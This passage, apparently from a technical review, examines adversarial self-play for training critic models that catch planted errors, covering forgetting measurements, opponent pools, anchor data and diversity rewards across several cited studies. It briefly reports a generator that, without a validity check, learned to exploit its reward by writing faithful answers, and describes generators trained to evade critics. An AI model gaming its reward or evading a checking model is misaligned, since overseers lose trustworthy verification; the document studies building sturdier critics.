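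The compute needed to generate errors depends mainly on how many the critic needs. Producing 51 old errors takes about the same amount of text whether they come from five generators or 50, but running each of 50 models for a single error is inefficient. A system could load five generators for ten batches, then switch to the next five. This would reduce how often models are loaded, but it wouldn't reduce dilution, because each of the 50 would still supply about one error per batch on average.

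Stored errors can be reused without running the past versions that generated them. They also take up so little space that the number of examples per training batch will limit the size of a pool of them long before storage does.

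## Measuring forgetting, and what the experiments show

An opponent pool takes up training time and storage, so a developer needs to know whether it changes what the critic can catch. Scoring every saved critic against every saved generator tests this directly. Average accuracy on a public benchmark is not enough, because a critic may get better at common mistakes while losing the ability to catch an older kind. None of the systems described so far has a complete published set of critic-generator scores, though SPC comes close.

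### Scoring every critic against every generator

The test uses problems that neither model saw in training. Each saved generator plants errors in the same problems, and a check that doesn't depend on any critic removes the harmless edits. Each saved critic then judges all the remaining errors, along with the original version of every altered step. Its judgments of the errors give a detection rate for each pairing of generator and critic, and its judgments of the originals give a false alarm rate.

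This invented example compares two three-round training runs for a critic, one using only the latest errors and the other using a pool. The table shows detection rates in percent. Every critic has a false alarm rate of 8 percent.

| Training | Critic from round | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-only | 1 | 90 | 52 | 38 |
| Latest-only | 2 | 84 | 86 | 55 |
| Latest-only | 3 | 66 | 78 | 80 |
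| Pool | 1 | 90 | 52 | 38 |
| Pool | 2 | 89 | 83 | 54 |
| Pool | 3 | 88 | 84 | 75 |

Forgetting shows up when reading down a column. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, use the standard measure from continual learning, which subtracts the final score on a task from the best earlier one. If d(i, j) is the detection rate of critic i on generator j, and T is the last round, then

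forgetting on generator j = max(d(1, j), …, d(T − 1, j)) − d(T, j)

Under latest-only training, detection of generator 1's errors falls from 90 to 84 to 66 percent, a loss of 24 points. With a pool, it ends at 88 percent, a loss of 2 points. For generator 2, the loss is 8 points under latest-only training and −1 point with a pool, meaning that later training with the pool improved detection.

Training on the pool lowers detection on the newest generator from 80 to 75 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the mistakes the critic will encounter in use. Suppose they all resemble the errors of generator 1 or generator 3. The pool raises detection of mistakes like generator 1's by 22 points, so latest-only training catches more overall only if at least 82 percent of the mistakes resemble generator 3's.

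A training log normally records only each critic's score against the current generator. Under latest-only training, those scores are 90, 86 and 80 percent. They fall because the generator improves, and they don't show that detection of generator 1's errors has dropped to 66 percent.

The formula gives a loss of zero for a critic that always caught only 40 percent of a generator's errors, so the detection rates have to appear next to the losses. It also exaggerates forgetting when there are many checkpoints, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose ten earlier critics and the final one all have a true detection rate of 90 percent, each judges 400 errors, and their misses are independent. The best earlier score will be about 92 percent on average, so the formula will give a loss of about 2 points even though nothing was forgotten. Choosing the best earlier critic on half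 of the errors and measuring its lead over the final one on the other half avoids this.

The example treats generators 2 and 3 as the same in both training runs, but a generator that trains against a different critic will learn different errors, which makes the runs harder to compare. Developers can test both final critics on the generators from both runs. Or they can train both critics on errors from one fixed series of generators, which makes the comparison cleaner but stops the generator from responding to the critic.

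### How false alarms can imitate forgetting

SPC's results on human-labelled steps show that detection rates alone can be very misleading. Chen and colleagues tested the critic before adversarial training and after each of two rounds. One test set contained 1,341 pairs of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K, a large collection of labelled mathematical reasoning. The other came from DeltaBench, which covers the much longer solutions that reasoning models write.

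| Critic | PRM800K detection | PRM800K false alarms | DeltaBench detection | DeltaBench false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 74.2% | 32.2% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Round 1 | 86.1% | 40.6% | 49.3% | 31.6% |
| Round 2 | 76.9% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 31.8% |

On PRM800K, the first round raised detection by 11.9 points, but it also raised the share of correct steps that the critic flagged by 8.4 points. The second round lowered both rates. The formula gives 9.2 points of forgetting when applied to detection alone, although the critic's average accuracy on correct and incorrect steps rose from 72.8 to 75.8 percent. On DeltaBench it gives 11.2 points, while average accuracy rose from 54.9 to 60.5 percent over the two rounds. In both cases the critic had mostly become less likely to flag steps.

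The first round made the critic object more often on PRM800K and less often on DeltaBench, so a false alarm rate measured on one kind of material can't be used to correct a detection rate measured on another. This is why the test above uses the original of each altered step. The difficulty of the problems also matters. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. If a later generator plants its errors in harder problems, the critic's detection and false alarm rates may both change for that reason alone.

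The cleanest way to compare critics is to give them all the same false alarm rate. SPC's critic returns only a verdict, not a score, but a developer could sample ten verdicts per step and flag the step if enough of them are negative. The developer would use correct steps to set a separate threshold for each critic.

### SPC's critics against its generators

Chen and colleagues started both SPC models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They first trained the generator on 13,000 examples of a correct step turning into an incorrect one, and the critic on 21,800 short critiques that they had checked against human labels. The resulting models played the first round of games, which supplied 6,400 training examples for the critic and 6,000 for the generator.

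The conference version of the paper reports how often each generator fooled the first two critics. Subtracting those figures from 100 gives detection rates:

| Critic | Generator 0 | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 0 (before self-play) | 79.4% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Critic 1 (after round 1) | 87.9% | 86.8% | 85.2% |
| Critic 2 (after round 2) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

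Critic 1 trained only on generator 0's errors, but the share of errors it caught was 19.3 points higher than critic 0's against generator 1 and 15.5 points higher against generator 2. Its training evidently carried over to the next two generators. This differs from the game in which the critic can check for only one type of error, and it suggests that SPC's generators changed how difficult their errors were to catch more than they changed the type of error.

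Some of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to flag steps as wrong, whether or not they are. Critic 1's detection rate on generator 0's errors rose by 8.5 points, almost exactly as much as its false alarm rate on PRM800K. The two rates were measured on different steps, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but Chen and colleagues report no false alarm rates for the games themselves. The larger gains on generators 1 and 2 are harder to explain this way.

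The table lacks the row needed to measure forgetting. By the end of round 1, the critic had trained against only one generator, so it had no earlier one to forget. Critic 2 trained on errors from two generators, but nobody has reported whether it still catches generator 0's errors.

### Why one version of SPC's second round failed

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of running the second round. Both mixed the new data with first-round data, which makes SPC a small test of training on past errors.

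| Games that supplied the new data | How often the generator won | Critic's starting weights | Accuracy on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 against critic 1 | 13.2% | Not stated | 72.0% |
| Generator 1 against critic 0 | 32.5% | Critic 0 | 77.7% |

Accuracy on ProcessBench was 76.8 percent after round 1. It then fell by 4.8 points in the version where generator 1 played the newest critic, even though the training mixture included first-round data. The test used 3,400 steps, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop of this size. Accuracy also fell, from 75.0 to 71.6 percent, in a second run with the same matchup but a simpler way of selecting examples. The 0.9-point gain in the successful version is small enough to be chance.

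The team attributes the failure to the game being too one-sided. A critic that wins 87 percent of the time has little left to learn, and it may overfit to the few errors it misses. This is plausible given how SPC builds its examples. The critic writes four critiques of each planted error, and the system looks for a correct one and an incorrect one to contrast. If all errors were equally hard, about 78 percent of generator 1's errors would produce such a pair against critic 0, but only 43 percent would against critic 1.

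Harmless edits that pass the validity check could add to the problem. If they were 5 percent of the supposed errors and both critics accepted them, they would make up 15 percent of critic 0's apparent misses and 38 percent of critic 1's. SPC's check is strict, so the true figures may be much lower.

SPC trains on stored critiques, and the two versions also differ in which model wrote them. In the successful version, critic 0 wrote all of them and was also the model being trained. In the failed version, critic 0 wrote the first-round critiques and critic 1 wrote the rest, so some came from a different model whichever critic the run started from. If the run started from critic 1, that critic also trained on the first-round data a second time, which would fit the suggestion of overfitting.

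The two versions therefore differ in the balance of the game, the source of the critiques and perhaps the starting weights. Both included old errors, so comparing them gives little evidence about the value of those errors. Running each version again without the first-round data would have tested that.

### Progress without a pool in Hallucination Self-Play

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang et al., 2026) trains a critic to find claims that a source document does not support. The error generator reads a question and some passages, then writes a plausible answer that the passages contradict or do not support. The answer counts as a valid error if it omits the known correct answer or names a person, place or other entity found in neither the question nor the passages.

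The critic judges each answer ten times. If it catches the error at least once, the generator's reward is the share of attempts in which the critic missed it. If the critic never catches the error, the generator gets no reward, which discourages errors that are too hard to learn from and removes the reward for some mislabelled answers. Without the validity check, the generator learned to write faithful answers. The team inspected ten of them and found no real hallucinations, compared with nine out of ten when the check was used.

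Yang and colleagues start each round from the critic's latest weights and use the newest generator, and they describe no store of past errors. The critic's average F1 on RAGTruth, a benchmark with human labels, still rose from 72.9 to 73.8 to 74.3 over three rounds. (F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that were right.) In a second experiment with another base model, the average over the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact rose from 82.5 before self-play to 83.8 and then 84.4. Training against only the latest generator can evidently improve a critic for at least two or three rounds.

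The team then repeated the second experiment without training the generator. After one round the critic scored 83.3, nearly as high as in the full system. After the second it scored 73.6, well below where it had started, and its scores fell on all 11 datasets. Both experiments used the same amount of reinforcement learning, so Yang and colleagues credit the later gains to the improving generator.

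This collapse cannot be forgetting of an earlier opponent, since the opponent never changed. It suggests that too much practice on easy errors can harm the critic as well as waste time, possibly because the critic learns some superficial feature of the generator's answers that doesn't help with real hallucinations. A pool dominated by one old generator might cause the same problem, but the frozen generator here supplied every planted error, and a smaller share might be harmless. The frozen generator was also the untrained base model, and a frozen copy of a trained one might have stayed useful for longer.

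The full system's rising average conceals some losses. Between rounds 1 and 2, the critic's scores fell on three datasets:

| Dataset | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 | Loss from best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (relabelled subset) | 93.5 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 5.4 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 83.8 | 89.1 | 83.5 | 5.6 |
| Reveal | 93.3 | 95.6 | 93.3 | 2.3 |

On each of the other eight datasets, the final score was the highest. The forgetting formula gives an average of almost exactly zero over all 11 datasets, because the gains cancel the losses.

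The RAGTruth subset is the most likely case of forgetting. The critic's initial training examples appear to have come from RAGTruth, while self-play used questions from a different dataset, HotpotQA, and the critic's score on the subset fell in both rounds. But in the team's other experiment, performance on the main RAGTruth benchmark kept rising. Chance could also explain part of the losses, since two equally good critics could easily differ by 5 points on a test of 100 examples. An F1 score can also fall because the critic has become more or less ready to object.

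None of these datasets contains errors from an earlier generator, either. To measure forgetting, the team would have to compare the round 1 and round 2 critics on errors from the round 1 generator.

### Current and past opponents in Big 2

Patwa's experiment with the card game Big 2, described earlier, is evidence against spending training time on old opponents that a learner can already beat. The table gives win rates in four-player games against three copies of the same simple test player. There are three kinds of test player, of which "smart" is the strongest. A player as strong as its opponents would win 25 percent of the time.

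| Learning method | Training opponents | Against random players | Against greedy players | Against smart players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current version | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart player only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current version | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Past versions | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
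| Monte Carlo Q | Smart player only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Agents trained only against the smart player were worse at beating it than agents trained against themselves. Patwa suggests that agents encounter a narrow range of situations when their opponent is fixed, which resembles what happened with the frozen generator in Hallucination Self-Play.

But the training methods also collected different amounts of data. All four seats supplied training examples when an agent played its current version, but seats occupied by past versions supplied none. Each run lasted 320,000 games, so an agent facing three past versions would have learned from about a quarter as many decisions. That could account for the whole difference. Critic training avoids this problem if the batch size is fixed.

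Patwa also expects that the variety of past opponents might help in longer runs. *VisExMEM* (2026) provides some support for this. It compares training an evaluator of multimodal content with and without replaying data from earlier training stages. After one stage, the version without replay scored higher, averaging 70.7 over five benchmarks against 69.0 for the version with replay. After the next stage, the version without replay had dropped to 68.2, while the other had risen to 73.3. A comparison that stopped after the first stage would therefore have favoured the method that did worse later. The replayed data came from different training tasks rather than past adversaries, so with an opponent pool the benefit could appear at a quite different point in training.

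### The nearest tests of old data in critic training

No published experiment appears to vary only the share of past errors in a critic's training and then measure which errors the critic detects. The closest is an ablation in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025). Its method, RARO, uses only expert answers to train a model to reason. A critic compares an expert's answer with the model's and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. The model earns a reward when the critic picks the wrong one.

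To prevent forgetting, the team drew half of the critic's examples from a buffer that holds all of the model's past answers. On DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 29.6 percent before training to 41.3 percent with the buffer, but only to 35.4 percent without it. Removing the buffer therefore eliminated about half of the gain. Removing any other component made a smaller difference, including the critic's written reasoning (35.9 percent without it) and the option to declare a tie (38.6 percent).

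This is better evidence for old data than anything from SPC or Hallucination Self-Play, because the ablation changes only the buffer. The gap is also more than twice its standard error, but that error accounts only for the choice of test problems, and another training run might give a different gap. The main question remains open because the experiment measures how well the model solves problems and does not test whether the critic can still recognise the model's old answers. The critic and the model share one set of weights in RARO, so old examples may also have helped the model's reasoning directly. The critic also looks for differences between an expert's answer and a model's, which need not be errors.

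Replay can also improve a final score without reducing forgetting, as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found for language models that learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. On a set of algorithmic puzzles, replaying all earlier tasks raised the final average from 49.9 to 63.3 percent. But scores on earlier tasks hardly changed during later training, rising by 1.6 points without replay and 1.2 points with it. Replay must therefore have helped mainly by making the model better at each task in the first place. Replaying only the previous task raised the final average slightly more, to 66.3 percent.

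If the same thing happened in RARO, the buffer could have helped even though the critic would have forgotten nothing without it. A table of each critic's scores against each generator would distinguish the two explanations. With less forgetting, scores would fall less down the columns, while better learning would raise a critic's scores on the generators it was training against at the time.

In the same experiments, replay helped only when the current model answered the old questions again. When the model trained on answers that its earlier versions had written, the final average was 47.5 percent, slightly worse than with no replay. SPC's second round reused old critiques as well as old errors, so its failed version might have done better with fresh critiques from the current critic.

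### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The case for a pool is weaker if critics don't forget much. SPC, APRM and Hallucination Self-Play all update their critics mainly by reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs. Several recent studies have found that reinforcement learning does less damage to a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples written by someone else.

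*RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, using a wide range of settings. It then compared forgetting between models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the earlier abilities, and the difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses on earlier tasks. Forgetting also increased with the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between a model's outputs and those of the starting model.

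In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They attribute it to training on the model's own current outputs, not to the penalty many systems impose for moving away from the starting model. Training on outputs that were only approximately current also showed promise for reducing forgetting, which matters for systems such as SPC that collect a large batch of critiques before training on it.

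Liang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A correct answer to 2 + 2 can be "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". A model that imitates a teacher also learns the teacher's preference among these wordings, and they prove that this can cause mistakes on an earlier task even if every training example is correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness creates no such preference if the model starts without one. Their analysis uses a single linear layer with exact gradients, which is far simpler than a critic that writes out its reasoning. But the initial SPC critic did learn by imitating critiques that GPT-4 had rewritten into a standard format, and its later training kept a small imitation term.

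Reinforcement learning's advantage has exceptions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3 model trained with supervised fine-tuning outperformed the models trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The supervised examples came from a larger Qwen3 model, and a Gemma model trained on the same examples forgot much more. Reinforcement learning may also preserve more partly because the model learns more slowly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits intact, but the model took longer to adapt to scientific questions. In that study, KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting.

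These studies all look at abilities that a model had before fine-tuning, whereas a critic learns to catch generator 1's errors during adversarial training. A penalty for moving away from the starting model therefore does not protect that ability. In both SPC and Hallucination Self-Play, the penalty is based on the distance from the critic as it was before self-play, when it had not yet learned from any of the generators. If anything, the penalty pulls the critic back towards a version that missed more of their errors. Using the critic from the end of the previous round as the reference would give some protection, though neither team tested this.

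Reinforcement learning may still help indirectly, by making each round's changes smaller. If so, a critic trained this way might need only occasional practice on old errors, while one trained by imitation might need much more. This prediction is untested for critics.

A lower learning rate can also limit forgetting without old data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that this works for ordinary fine-tuning but requires many more training steps, whereas replaying a model's original training data allows a high learning rate without much forgetting. A fair test of an opponent pool should therefore include a critic trained at a lower learning rate against only the latest generator.

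It should also compare critics that have learned the newest generator's errors equally well, as the *RL's Razor* experiments did. In the example at the start of this section, the final pool critic catches 75 percent of generator 3's errors and the latest-only critic catches 80 percent. Partway through the third round, the latest-only critic would also have caught about 75 percent. If it still caught 72 percent of generator 1's errors then, the pool critic's advantage on those errors would be 16 points instead of 22.

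## Keeping the range of errors broad

An opponent pool can preserve only the kinds of error that the generator has already planted. If none of the saved generators can plant a misapplied theorem, which is the kind of error APRM's critic missed, saving more versions won't help.

Versions from the same training run are especially likely to share blind spots. *PopGen* (2026) describes this problem in cooperative games, where checkpoints from one run behave similarly and differ only in skill. Training several agents from different random seeds adds some variety, but not reliably. In a task with four possible meeting points, groups of four separately trained agents chose 2.8 different points on average, about the same as the 2.7 expected from random choices. In one of the five groups, all four agents chose the same point.

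A larger set of separately trained opponents can still help. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) found that, in two simple games, new attackers needed more training to beat an agent that had trained against a larger population. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), agents' ratings in a capture-the-flag game rose from 751 with a population of one to 1,123 with eight, then only to 1,145 with 16. Population size made no difference in two other environments.

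*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) builds its pool of training partners from several runs, includes their earlier checkpoints, and also tests partners with different network architectures. Varying the base model may be more useful for error generators, because different models make different mistakes. Choi and colleagues found that one small coding model's bugs tended to involve misused types and library functions, while another's more often involved edge cases.

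### Measuring breadth

The simplest measure is a count of planted errors by type. If p_i is the share of type i, entropy summarises the counts in one number:

H = −(p_1 × ln p_1 + … + p_n × ln p_n)

Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of types, which equals n when all n types are equally common. In the earlier example of choosing snapshots, snapshot 40 planted 70 percent miscounts, 20 percent misread rules and 10 percent unweighted averages, equivalent to 2.2 equally common types. Snapshot 60, with shares of 10, 65 and 25 percent, scores 2.4. An equal mixture of the two scores 2.8, so a pool can be broader than any of its members. But the score doesn't show whether every snapshot is missing a fourth type.

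APRM's entropy bonus rewards a different kind of variety, since a generator can word the same miscount in a hundred ways.

Automatic measures can also miss repetition when the wording varies. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Zero, a system in which one model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch. During training, the wording became more varied, but the questions increasingly required the same methods. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may lead to the same equations as one about cars and motorcycles.

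To detect this, the team had a model turn each question into a short Python function with neutral variable names. An embedding model then converted the functions into lists of numbers, which the team compared to measure similarity. GPT-4o also judged whether each new question duplicated any of the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent in R-Zero and fell from 59 to 53 percent in R-Diverse, the team's own system. GPT-4o was told to answer "duplicate" when in doubt, so the trends are more informative than the percentages themselves.

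A comparison of planted errors should cover only the changes made to the solutions, because solutions to unrelated problems can contain the same mistake. Choi and colleagues do this for code by comparing the edits that turn correct programs into buggy ones.

A varied set of errors may still be irrelevant to real work, so developers also need to test the critic on mistakes from outside the training game. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) illustrates the risk in a competitive game, where an agent's win rate in self-play stayed near 50 percent while its win rate against a random player fell to 21.6 percent. After the researchers mixed other opponents into training, the average over ten runs was about 77 percent, judging by the reported test statistics.

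Outside scores are most informative when broken down by error type. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a code-writing model with help from a critic and reports the remaining errors in seven categories. Errors fell in all seven, with the largest relative reduction, 34 percent, in import and library errors. These figures measure the code-writing model's mistakes rather than the critic's detection rate, but the same breakdown would work for detection.

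A critic trained on planted errors may still miss real ones, even when the two closely match. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* found this problem in models that correct their own work.

### Anchored Self-Play

Anchor data are errors that developers take from a fixed outside source and mix into training. The most detailed test of them comes from code repair, where Choi and colleagues trained one model both to plant bugs and to fix them. The reward in ordinary self-play did not favour realistic bugs, and the model's success on bugs from outside sources rose early in training and later fell, most clearly for bugs that people had written or edited.

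Anchored Self-Play (ASP) adds a reference set of 900 bugs, divided equally among four sources:

- bugs that people inserted into correct programs;
- incorrect model-written programs that people then edited;
- failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model;
- failed attempts by GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model.

The system uses the reference set in two ways. The first is reference mixing, which sometimes replaces a generated bug with a reference bug for the same task. Only the fixing role learns from these examples, because the generator did not write them.

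The second is a similarity reward for the generator. The system finds the five reference edits most similar to each new bug, averages their similarity scores and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the generator's reward for a valid bug:

reward = difficulty reward + 0.2 × (similarity − recent average similarity)

The system also limits the size of the similarity adjustment. The difficulty reward is 1 if the fixer succeeds in one, two or three of its four attempts, and −0.2 if it always or never succeeds. If two bugs both earn 1 for difficulty and have similarity scores of 0.7 and 0.5, against a recent average of 0.6, their total rewards are 1.02 and 0.98 respectively. This small difference can still matter because the training algorithm compares the four bugs generated for each task and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If all four earn 1 for difficulty, similarity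 alone determines which ones the generator learns to produce more often.

The main test used 127 new programming tasks, each with one bug from every source. The table shows the percentage of bugs each model fixed in one attempt.

| Source of the bug | Before training | Self-play | ASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted by people | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Model-written, edited by people | 30.8 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
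| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.0 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

ASP averaged 7.0 points higher than ordinary self-play. The gain on bugs that people deliberately inserted was only 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 programs. Most of the benefit came from the two sets of failed model attempts, which are arguably the most natural bugs in the test because the models made them while trying to solve the tasks.

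Reference mixing alone raised the average by 0.4 points over self-play, and the similarity reward alone raised it by 1.8. Together they raised it by far more than the sum of these gains, possibly because the generator supplies many variations on realistic bugs while the reference bugs give the fixer continued practice on the originals. Training only by imitating the correct solutions to bugs from the four sources gave an average of about 21 percent, lower than the untrained model's.

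The size of ASP's advantage depends on which version of self-play it is compared with. In the main results, self-play still fixes more human-inserted bugs than the untrained model, despite the decline during training. The team used separate validation tasks to choose checkpoints, so the reported model may come from before the worst of the decline. In another comparison in the same paper, self-play averages only 20.9 percent and ASP 35.5 percent. Self-play did no better there when separate models planted and fixed the bugs, which matters for critics because they usually don't share weights with their generators.

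The reference bugs and the test bugs also come from the same four sources, which favours ASP. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs, ASP fixed 60.3 percent and self-play fixed 58.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the team trained both methods on DebugBench tasks, ASP led by 66.3 to 58.7 percent. Reference bugs therefore seem to help most when they resemble the mistakes the model will face. Using only human-inserted bugs as references gave the best score on bugs of that kind, at 67.5 percent, but lowered the overall average to 34.4 percent.

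Critic training could use both parts of the method by including some real mistakes in the data and giving the generator a small bonus for valid errors that resemble them. As in OpenAI's prover-verifier game, each source should supply correct work as well as mistakes, so that the critic can't identify mistakes by the source's style.

### Outside opponents in a card game

Keeping outside opponents in training may weaken a model against opponents from its own training system. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested this in Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Each agent trained for 1.25 million games against 30 fixed players and past copies of itself, which were saved every 10,000 games and never deleted. The fixed players included a random player, a rule-based program and agents trained with five different algorithms.

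One version required the system to choose opponents from the fixed players at least 40 percent of the time. Unlike a minimum share for old generators, this rule guarantees games against opponents that never came from the agent's own self-play. Prioritized sampling could also pick fixed players in the remaining games, so their share was 58 to 60 percent near the end of training.

Ananda Kumar then tested the strongest saved agents against two language models that neither version had trained against, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B.

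| Result | No minimum (5 agents) | 40% minimum (3 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' win rate against the agents | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Agents' win rate against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Agents' win rate against the rule-based program | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Average rank among the 20 strongest trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

The minimum share halved the language models' win rate, but the agents trained with it finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the tournament among trained agents. Only the language models tested the agents against unfamiliar opponents, because the random player and the rule-based program were already in the training pool.

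The evidence is also weaker than the number of agents suggests. The five agents in one column are checkpoints from a single training run, the three in the other column are checkpoints from another, and every run used the same random seed. The language models played hundreds of games against each agent, so luck in those games is unlikely to explain the gap, but another pair of training runs might produce a different gap.

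The trade-off can also be avoided. The tournament winner trained without a minimum share and with a different set of fixed players. It won all 19 of its matches against other trained agents and 92.2 percent of its games against the language models, close to the 92.8 percent won by the best agents trained with the minimum.

For a critic, the outside opponents would be real mistakes, and the other trained agents would be generators trained to evade it. A critic that reviews ordinary work could accept a slightly lower detection rate on the newest generator if it caught more real mistakes. Missing more of that generator's errors would be more serious for a critic whose verdicts are used as a training reward.

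### Rewarding new kinds of error

Rewarding difficulty does not by itself produce variety. Wei and colleagues describe a "tunnel-vision" generator that keeps adjusting a single task, for example by setting longer and longer multiplications. The solver gets problems of the right difficulty but learns little beyond that task. An error generator could similarly hide the same miscount in ever longer calculations.

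R-Diverse discourages this by penalising new questions that resemble those from earlier rounds. It measures a question's similarity to its closest match in memory and its average similarity to everything stored there. The penalty is

0.5 × (closest − 0.5) + 0.5 × (average − 0.25)

with negative differences counted as zero. If a question has a closest match of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35, its penalty is 0.25. That is half of the largest reward a question can earn for being suitably difficult. Looking only at the closest match would allow the generator to keep producing slight variations on a familiar topic, and the average discourages this.

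The system also draws 30 percent of the solver's training data from earlier rounds. With a four-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose in every round, from 42.6 percent before training to 52.6 percent after five rounds. R-Zero's average peaked at 49.1 percent after three rounds and fell to 42.9 percent after five.

Li and colleagues tested the two uses of memory by removing them separately and together. The final average fell by 2.7 points without the penalty for resembling earlier questions, by 1.4 points without the old training data, and by 3.0 points without either. The old data therefore made little difference unless the penalty was also in place. These differences are small for such a noisy average. Between rounds 2 and 4, the full system's score on one small benchmark rose from 2.2 to 16.0 percent, which alone raised the seven-benchmark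 average by about two points.

In a test much like the forgetting test for critics, the team also tried the solver from every round on 200 questions from each round. On questions from the first four rounds, the final solver scored between 1.5 points below and 3.5 points above the best earlier solver. The full system therefore showed little forgetting, although the team published no matching table for a version without replay.

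These results come from models trained to solve problems, not from critics. A novelty penalty could also make an error generator's mistakes less realistic. People and models often repeat the same arithmetic slips, but the penalty would push the generator away from those slips once it had planted a few. The critic would then need old errors or anchor data to keep practicing on them.

A milder option is to reward variety only within each batch. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the variety of a model's wrong answers correlates strongly with how well reinforcement learning works. Its method adjusts the penalty for each wrong answer according to how common that error is, which improved results in mathematics and coding. A similar rule for an error generator could split one reward among successful errors of the same type. If a batch contained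 seven successful miscounts and one successful wrong unit, each miscount would earn a seventh of a point and the wrong unit a full point. As with R-Zero's penalty, the rule would work only if the system could recognise the same error in different wording.

### Turning failed repairs into new bugs

Failed repairs can supply useful errors in addition to those planted deliberately. In Wei and colleagues' Self-play SWE-RL, when the model fails to repair a bug, the program it leaves can become a new repair task. These bugs resemble a programmer's accidental mistakes, whereas many of the planted ones involve deleting large pieces of code. The system recycles a failed repair only once, because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

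The full system solved 10.4 percentage points more problems than the starting model on one benchmark of real software issues and 7.8 points more on another. No experiment removes only the recycled bugs, so their contribution is unknown. The team also compared ways of planting bugs. Plain instructions gave the worst results, and combining code deletion with undoing past changes to the project gave the best, which suggests that real material can broaden a generator's output.

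A model that trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept planting new bugs. But the first model also got no practice planting bugs, and the team did not test a mix of saved and new bugs. For opponent pools, the result is evidence against relying entirely on old errors, but not against including some.

A critic could learn from models' failed solutions in the same way. When a model's program fails its tests, the program contains a real mistake that no generator had to invent. In mathematics, a wrong final answer shows that the solution contains a mistake, but someone still has to find the faulty step before a step-level critic can learn from it. These mistakes also reflect the weaknesses of the model that wrote the solutions, so using several models would give more variety.

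### Mixing original and adversarial data

Training too heavily on adversarial examples can also harm performance on ordinary material. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a small classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model writes new examples, and the system keeps those the classifier gets wrong if three other models all agree on the correct label. It then groups these failures by similarity.

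A small policy network chooses which groups to use for retraining. It is a contextual bandit, a learner that chooses among options using information about each one and then receives a reward based on how well the choice worked. The reward rises with accuracy on difficult validation examples and falls if accuracy on ordinary examples drops or if the network uses more data.

The system combines the chosen failures with the original training data. The table shows test accuracy for the strongest version at three of the five ratios tested.

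| Test set | Adversarial data only | One original example per adversarial example | One original example per four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.5% | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial NLI | 79.1% | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 69.4% | 72.0% |

Adding some original data improved accuracy on all three tests, but the best ratio is uncertain. The smallest nonzero share tested was one original example for every four adversarial ones, so an even smaller share might have done better. According to the paper, each mixture adds more adversarial examples to the same original set, so the mixtures also differ in total size, and some of the improvement may come from having more data.

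For a critic, the original data would be ordinary correct work and human-labelled mistakes from before adversarial training. This data would help the critic most in avoiding false alarms and catching common errors. It would add new kinds of error only if it included some that the generator never planted.

### Choosing what to try first

The choice depends on what the critic is missing, which developers can test before changing the training mixture.

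| Test result | First remedy to try |
|---|---|
| The critic misses errors from old generators that it used to catch | An opponent pool |
| The critic catches generated errors but misses real ones | Anchor data |
| New generators keep planting the same few kinds of error | A diversity reward |
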